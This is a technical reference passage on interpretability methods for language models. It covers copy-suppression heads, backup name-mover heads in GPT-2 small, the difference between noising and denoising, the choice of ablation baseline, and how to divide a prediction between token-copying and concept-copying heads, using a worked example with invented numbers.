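A model may copy less because its semantic route has improved or because it has learned to suppress copying. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found learned suppression in a task that depends little on meaning. The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should prefer "Mary", the name that appears only once.

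Early in training, Pythia models became worse than chance at picking the right name. After 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model gave the right name the higher probability in only 32% of prompts, though it later got nearly all of them right. The 410-million and one-billion-parameter models had a similar dip, as did nine other training runs of the smallest model. The smallest model's loss on ordinary text fell steadily throughout this period, so it didn't reveal the dip.

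Dahiya and Blondin used one set of prompts to find heads that favoured the repeated name and a separate set to test them. They replaced the heads' outputs with averages from prompts in which no name repeated. This increased the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one in every model, by 0.80 in the smallest. To check that the heads were copying, they replaced only what the heads read at the first "John" with what they would have read at a different name. The heads' output shifted toward that name.

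They then traced the head that most strongly lowers the repeated name at the end of training. In the smallest model, this head was almost inactive when performance was worst:

| Measurement | Worst point | 1,000 steps later | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the second "John" | 0.9% | 85% | 93% |
| Direct effect on the logit of "John" | −0.03 | −1.34 | −6.22 |

To test whether this head could have prevented the errors, the researchers copied its final weights into the model at its worst point and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose from 32% to 69%. Across the three models, the copied weights closed 35% to 68% of the gap in logit difference between the worst point and the end of training. Other components must contribute too. Removing the head from the finished models left accuracy between 78% and 99%.

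The same information can also hurt a prediction at one stage of training and help it later. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second "John" with random values, the logit difference rose by 0.92 at the checkpoint where the information hurt most, but fell by 4.13 at the end of training. A component's effect on an answer at one checkpoint may therefore not hold at others.

The experiments don't show why copying develops first. Suppression may become useful only once there is copying to suppress, or the order may depend on the training text. The order was similar in two GPT-2 models, where the heads that later suppressed the repeated name had almost no effect early in training.

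### Giving the model a separate output for copying

The design of a model also affects how it copies. In a standard model, attention heads can find the right earlier token, but the model must then express it through the same final matrix that scores the whole vocabulary. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a second output that points to earlier positions. It gives each position a weight and adds up the weights of positions that hold the same token. The model's final probability for token v mixes the two outputs:

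p(v) = (1 − λ) × p(v from the vocabulary) + λ × p(v from copying)

λ = c × (1 − s)

Here c is the probability that the standard output gives to a special "copy" token, and s is the weight that the copying output gives to a "nothing to copy" option. If c is 0.6 and s is 0.25, then λ is 0.45. If the standard output gives "river" a probability of 0.1 and the copying output gives it 0.8, the final probability is about 0.42. The model learns when to copy through ordinary next-token training, without any labels for copying.

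Godey and Artzi trained models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. On a random string of 64 tokens shown twice, the largest copy-paste models had four heads with a prefix-matching score above 0.3, while standard models had 13 to 15. Yet the copy-paste models with access to the full text predicted the second copy almost perfectly at every length tested. The standard models got worse as the strings grew longer, and at 1,024 tokens one did worse than guessing uniformly over its vocabulary.

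HAPAX models also have fewer induction heads, but they copy worse. So the number of induction heads is a poor measure of how much a model copies, especially when comparing different designs.

The researchers attribute the improvement to how training signals reach the rest of the network. The signal loses more than 99% of its strength on the way back through the standard output, because the vocabulary is much larger than the vector that feeds that output. The copying output preserves more of the signal because it chooses among the positions in the text, which are usually far fewer than the entries in the vocabulary. Two further experiments support this explanation. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers blocked the signal from the copying output to the earlier layers. Models that read text one byte at a time, with only 257 possible outputs, gained nothing from the new design.

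Copy-paste models also became better at predicting tokens that they did not copy. This may be because attention heads that no longer have to copy can process meaning instead, but the stronger training signal could also explain the improvement. Godey and Artzi did not look for concept induction heads, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

λ measures only the weight given to the copying output, not the surface route's share of a prediction. The copying output selects positions using vectors that may represent meaning, so it can select a word for its meaning and then copy the string. The standard output can also produce a token that the remaining induction heads have copied.

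## Redundant heads and how to compute the balance for one prediction

A standard language model has no separate copying output whose weight researchers could read, so they estimate each route's share of a prediction by removing or replacing components. This is difficult when several components can do the same job, because removing one may have little effect even if the prediction depends heavily on the group.

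Researchers have studied this problem most closely in GPT-2 small, using prompts in which Mary and John go to the store and the last clause is "John gave a drink to". The model should name the recipient, "Mary", rather than repeat "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified the attention heads the model uses for this task. The logit for the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than the logit for the other name, and the model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of prompts.

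### How GPT-2 small names the recipient

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards, patching the connections between heads to see which ones mattered. They found a circuit of 26 heads, out of 144 in the model. Its main steps are:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before. Duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the token after it.
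2. At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") attend to the second "John" and pass on this information, which makes later heads attend less to "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

These steps need only the identity and position of tokens, so the circuit belongs mainly to the surface route. Information about the position of the first "John" had a larger effect than information about which name it is. Induction heads usually copy the next token, but here they supply this position.

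The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which also promoted the false answer in the iPhone prompts. The circuit also includes the copy-suppressing heads from those experiments, 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the logit of "Mary".

### Removing the name movers

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now had a larger direct effect on the output. The researchers selected the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers, although only four behaved much like the originals.

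Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this compensation in more detail. In their experiment, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' extra output was helping to preserve the answer.

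A circuit can also seem to explain a model fully when it doesn't. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit with no backup or copy-suppressing heads. By itself, it came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit came within 0.46. The smaller circuit fell short only when they removed the same heads from it and from the full model, because the full model still had its backups. The 26-head circuit did better on most of these tests, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between circuit and model, so even this unusually well-studied circuit is incomplete.

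Wang and colleagues suspected that backups develop because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a model. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that layers compensate for each other even in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that models of different sizes and families compensate for the loss of single heads, though usually incompletely.

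Redundancy also appears in very small models. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model, again without dropout, to copy the label of a matching image. Removing the strongest of the eight heads in the second layer lowered accuracy from almost 100% to about 98%. Keeping that head and removing the other seven also gave about 98%. Singh and colleagues therefore warn against relying only on removal, which would make this head look nearly irrelevant even though it can do almost the whole task.

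### New help or less opposition

An answer can survive an ablation because a component that opposed it now does so less, even if no other mechanism has taken over. McDougall and colleagues found that the two copy-suppressing heads account for 39% of the compensation after researchers remove the name movers. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary" that these heads suppress, so they lower its logit less.

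Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose that much of what looks like compensation works this way. They asked four models of seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied these neurons' signal in steps, from its value on the original statement to its value on the opposite one, and measured how much each of 81 later components then supported the right answer:

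contribution = baseline + gain × dose

A dose of 1 is the original signal, 0 is the midpoint between the two statements, and −1 is the signal for the opposite statement. The components' contributions changed roughly in a straight line with the dose, whereas a backup that switches on only after a failure should stay flat and then rise. 52 of the components had a reliably negative gain. These "counterweights" already opposed the main neurons in the intact model, and their opposition weakened as the signal did.

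This is good evidence for the proposal in this one task. The number of counterweights is weaker evidence, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. On the Mary and John prompts, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found more variety among the backup heads. Three of the four that resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Removing the name movers raised head 10.2's effect from 0.05 to 0.31 and changed head 11.2 from hurting the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

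A correct answer after removing the token heads doesn't prove that the concept heads have taken over, because a copy-suppressing head may just have less to suppress. Removing both sets of heads together, and holding known copy-suppressing heads at their original outputs, can help separate these explanations.

### Noising and denoising measure different effects

Redundancy also helps to explain why noising and denoising the same component can give different results. If Y is the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, the two effects are:

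noising effect = Y(clean run) − Y(clean run with the component's corrupted output)

denoising effect = Y(corrupted run with the component's clean output) − Y(corrupted run)

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect "pure", because it measures what the component adds while everything that bypasses it stays in the corrupted state. Noising measures the component while the rest of the model has its clean input, so it also includes the way the component works with other parts:

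noising effect = pure effect + interaction

In the invented example at the start of this reference, denoising a head raised the logit difference by 2 and noising it lowered the difference by 1. The interaction is therefore 1 − 2 = −1. The head matters less when the other components are clean, as we would expect if some of them can do the same job.

The researchers calculated both effects for every head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each corrupted prompt kept the sentence but replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so no name was repeated. These four heads show how far apart the results can be:

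| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 |

Noising ranks head 9.9 only 12th out of 144 heads and puts head 9.6 at 142nd, as if head 9.6 made the model's prediction worse. Denoising ranks these two heads first and second.

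But denoising fails on the other two heads. Noising ranks head 8.6 first and head 5.5 second, while denoising ranks them 133rd and 19th. These heads detect a repeated name or act on that information, and the corrupted prompt has no repeated name and neither of the two candidate answers. Restoring one of these heads can't help much when the rest of the model has nothing to apply its output to.

Neither ranking is sufficient, because noising tends to undervalue components that can replace each other and denoising tends to undervalue components that depend on each other. A study of the two routes is likely to have both problems, since token and concept heads may each be able to supply an English word, while a token induction head depends on a previous-token head to find the right place.

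### How the distance between prompts affects the result

The two rankings agree much better when the clean and corrupted prompts are similar. The table gives their rank correlation in GPT-2 small, where 1 means the same order:

| Task | Change to the prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a verb to its subject | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Naming the recipient | The names are swapped | 0.919 |
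| Naming the recipient | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.509 |
| Giving a year later than the first | The first year's last two digits become 01 | 0.513 |

For the more distant pairs, the correlation was even lower in some larger models. It fell to 0.15 for naming the recipient in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 for the task with years in GPT-2 XL.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a limit that explains this pattern:

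size of interaction ≤ change in component × change in what bypasses it × maximum curvature

Curvature measures how far the later layers depart from a linear response. When the prompts are similar, both changes are small, so the interaction must be small too. If the later layers only added the two changes together, the interaction would be zero no matter how different the prompts were.

A good pair of prompts changes the information that a route carries and as little else as possible, so the closest pair is not always the most useful. With swapped names, both prompts contain a repeated name, so patching reveals less about the heads that detect repetition. When noising was done with such a pair, all four induction heads, including head 5.5, ranked outside the top 26.

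### Choosing what to put in a component's place

Every ablation replaces a component's output with something, and Ahmad and colleagues show how much the choice can matter. On their scale, replacing a neuron's value with v gives this dose:

dose = 2 × (m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the original and opposite statements, and Δ is the opposite value minus the original one. Suppose the neuron has a value of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. Replacing 5 with the average, 4, gives a dose of 0, which removes the difference between the statements. Replacing 5 with zero gives a dose of −4, far beyond the −1 that the false statement would produce. When the false statement is the original, replacing its value of 3 with zero gives a dose of +4, which strengthens the signal that the replacement was meant to remove.

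The choice of replacement can change a study's conclusion. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits work better on the range of inputs used to find them. With resampling ablation, circuits had a small but significant advantage on those inputs in every model. There was no significant advantage in any model with mean ablation. With zero ablation, the advantage disappeared, and it reversed in two models. The copying heads in arithmetic also looked more or less important depending on the replacement.

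The choice of ablation method doesn't always matter. In the off-by-one addition task from *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, zero ablation, mean ablation and a replacement chosen for each prompt all stopped the model from adding the extra 1. A result is much more convincing when different methods agree like this.

Mean ablation depends on which texts supply the average. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names because an average over their usual prompts would have kept the information that a name was repeated. They also averaged separately for each sentence template to preserve the grammar. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) warns that mean ablation can still put a model in an unnatural state, and that it is an easier test than trying every value the component takes on ordinary text. It also reports that mean ablation finds much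 more complete circuits than activation patching. Li and Subramani describe optimal ablation, which instead uses the constant value that least harms the model's predictions.

The average over unrelated documents is still a reasonable main choice for measuring routes, and resampling from other prompts is a useful second test. If the two give very different estimates of the balance, the range is more informative than either estimate.

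Whole heads are also safer to intervene on than learned directions. On this task, Makelov and colleagues found a disputed direction in a feed-forward layer and a more credible one in the residual stream, where information about the names' positions should pass according to Wang and colleagues' circuit. Patching the more credible direction reversed the model's preference in 75% of cases, compared with 55% for patching the entire residual stream at that point. Since even this direction had more effect than the whole stream containing it, the size of its effect would be a poor measure of a route's normal share.

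### Preparing the measurement

Suppose we want to know how a model supplied "recover" at the end of the English vocabulary list. We could score the answer by subtracting the logit of "window" from that of "recover", provided "window" isn't in the list. A word from the list would be a poor comparison because the heads we want to study might raise its logit too. We should also record each logit separately.

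Next, we need prompts on which only one route works, such as the nonsense and French lists. Apart from the words, they should match the English list as closely as possible, with the same format and number of items.

We then choose the heads on data that we won't use for the final measurement. Otherwise, some heads will look important only because they happened to have a large effect on the prompts used to choose them. The token and concept copying scores can provide the initial sets. For very large models, a faster approximation to patching may be enough. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) searched for function vector heads in Llama-3.1-70B and found that such an approximation picked 95% of the top 20 heads that full patching picked. The study still measured the effect on behaviour by ablation, because patching one head and removing a set of heads are different interventions.

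These initial sets may lack backups. Gong and colleagues developed a way to find them:

growth = effect of removing a head after the main set is gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

On the Mary and John prompts, this ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. The advantage was less clear in eight other models. The heads the ranking selected accounted for more of the behaviour than random heads did in all eight, but they accounted for more than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

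This search should use the nonsense list to find backups for token heads and the French list to find backups for concept heads. With the English list, the search could mislabel concept heads as token-copying backups if removing the token heads makes the model depend more on the concept heads.

Some heads will probably rank high for both kinds of copying. We should move these from both sets into a third, shared set. Yin and Steinhardt did something similar when they compared induction heads with function vector heads, but they did not measure what the excluded heads contributed. We can measure this by ablating the shared set as well. If that has a large effect on the prediction, dividing the prediction between only two routes would be misleading.

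Before measuring the English list, we should check that each set of heads does what we chose it for. Removing the token heads should stop the model from copying nonsense but leave translation mostly intact, and removing the concept heads should do the reverse. Pythia-6.9b, for example, would fail this check because removing its token heads also damaged translation.

Finally, we need random control sets with the same number of heads from the same layers. They should go through every step of the experiment, including joint removal, since a model may still work after one removal but fail after two. Gong and colleagues also used a stricter control. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that did about as much damage as the name movers, and found that removing these sets didn't reveal the backups. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* instead repeats the whole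 selection process after exchanging the labels within pairs of prompts. This shows how large an effect the search could produce by chance.

### A worked example

With the heads chosen, the measurement needs four runs: the intact model, the model without token heads, the model without concept heads, and the model without either. Feucht and colleagues did not report the last of these for English copying, so the numbers here are invented:

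| Heads removed | Logit difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | |
| Token heads | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Concept heads | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.2 | 3.8 |

In the intact model, "recover" is about 55 times as likely as "window". It is still about 30 times as likely without token heads and 22 times as likely without concept heads, but the two words are almost equally likely when both sets are removed.

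The two single losses add up to 1.5, while the joint loss is 3.8. The difference is the interaction between the two sets:

interaction = joint loss − token loss − concept loss = 3.8 − 0.6 − 0.9 = 2.3

In this formula, a positive interaction means that each set matters more when the other is removed. The earlier table used the opposite sign, so replaceable heads had a negative interaction there. It subtracted a head's effect when the other components were corrupted from its effect when they were working, and this formula subtracts in the opposite order.

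A smaller interaction of the same form occurs in GPT-2 small's task with years. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing one feed-forward layer lowered the logit difference by 0.374 and removing another lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops.

To turn the four runs into shares, we can remove the two sets in either order and average each set's loss:

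| Order of removal | Loss from token heads | Loss from concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Token heads first | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| Concept heads first | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Average | 1.75 | 2.05 |

The averages add up to the joint loss of 3.8. The token heads account for 46% of this loss and the concept heads for 54%. The other 0.2 of the full logit difference of 4.0 comes from components outside the two sets. If removing both sets had left a difference of 2.0 instead, half of the prediction would be unexplained, and the shares would describe only the other half.

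### Why the split is a convention

The experiment determines the four scores and the interaction, but it doesn't determine how to divide the interaction. The model loses those 2.3 points only when both sets are missing, so neither set has a better claim to them. Averaging over the two orders gives half to each. Other rules give very different shares:

| How to assign the interaction | Token heads | Concept heads |
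|---|---|---|
| Half to each | 46% | 54% |
| In proportion to the single losses | 40% | 60% |
| All to the token heads | 76% | 24% |
| All to the concept heads | 16% | 84% |

The advantages of averaging are that it treats the sets alike and that its results always add up to the joint loss. Averaging is the simplest case of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's result among its members. Gong and colleagues mention an earlier method, Neuron Shapley, that applies the same idea to many components by averaging each one's effect over many combinations.

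The same split can describe very different predictions. Suppose that, in another prompt, removing the token heads lowers the logit difference by 1.75, removing the concept heads lowers it by 2.05, and removing both lowers it by 3.8. The shares are again 46% and 54%, but the interaction is zero. Removing only the token heads would lower the logit difference from 4.0 to 2.25 here, but only to 3.4 in the original example. The percentages alone don't show that the original prediction hardly depends on either set alone, so a report of the split has to include the interaction, which makes up 61% of the joint loss in that example.

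Splitting the joint loss between two sets of heads can hide a change in the direction of one set's effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit with all the other heads in GPT-2 small. Removing the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, removing the other heads lowered it by 1.44, and removing both lowered it by only 3.68. The other heads therefore raised the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was present and lowered it by about 1.08 when it was absent. Averaging over the two orders of removal would give them 5% of the joint loss. Percentages are also hard to interpret when removing a set improves the answer, as seemed to happen with the pronoun heads in two models.

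A large positive interaction doesn't prove that each route is sufficient on its own. Part of the interaction could come from heads that suppress the prediction, if they suppress it less when either route is removed. To test this, we could hold those heads at their original outputs and repeat the four runs. If the interaction shrank, some of the apparent redundancy came from reduced suppression.

### Using patching as a cross-check

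Patching is another way to measure the balance. In the ideal case, where the corrupted prompt removes exactly what the two ablations remove, noising the token heads would lower the logit difference by 0.6, and denoising them would raise it from 0.2 to 3.1, a gain of 2.9. The average of 0.6 and 2.9 is 1.75, the same figure we got from the two orders of removal. For the concept heads, the two effects would be 0.9 and 3.2.

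Denoising the token heads would recover 76% of the 3.8-point gap, and denoising the concept heads would recover 84%. These figures add up to 160% because either set can produce most of the gap without the other. Noising the same sets would remove only 16% and 24% of the gap. A researcher who used only denoising would therefore conclude that each set is nearly sufficient, while one who used only noising would conclude that neither matters much.

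Real results will not match this closely, because a corrupted prompt usually introduces another word instead of just removing "recover". But if ablation shows a large interaction and denoising either set restores almost nothing, we should suspect that the joint ablation damaged something else.

Patching can also show what information each set of heads carries. If we take the concept heads' outputs from a French list that ends in "saumons" and patch them into the English list, the model should tend to write "salmon". Patching in the token heads' outputs from a nonsense list should make the next nonsense token more likely. Ablation scores can't show this because they measure only how much worse the original answer became.

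### One prediction or many

The four runs can give a split for a single prompt, but that split may be unusual. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that for 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompts was larger than its average. It would therefore be better to calculate the four scores for each of many similar prompts and report the average and spread of the losses and the interaction.

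"Similar" may need a narrow definition. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each number, then ranked the connections in Gemma-2-2b by how much they mattered for each type. The rankings formed roughly five groups, with problems whose first number was longer in a different group from those whose second number was longer. If the order of two numbers can change which parts of a model matter, the balance for copying "recover" may not hold for a longer word or a list in a different format.
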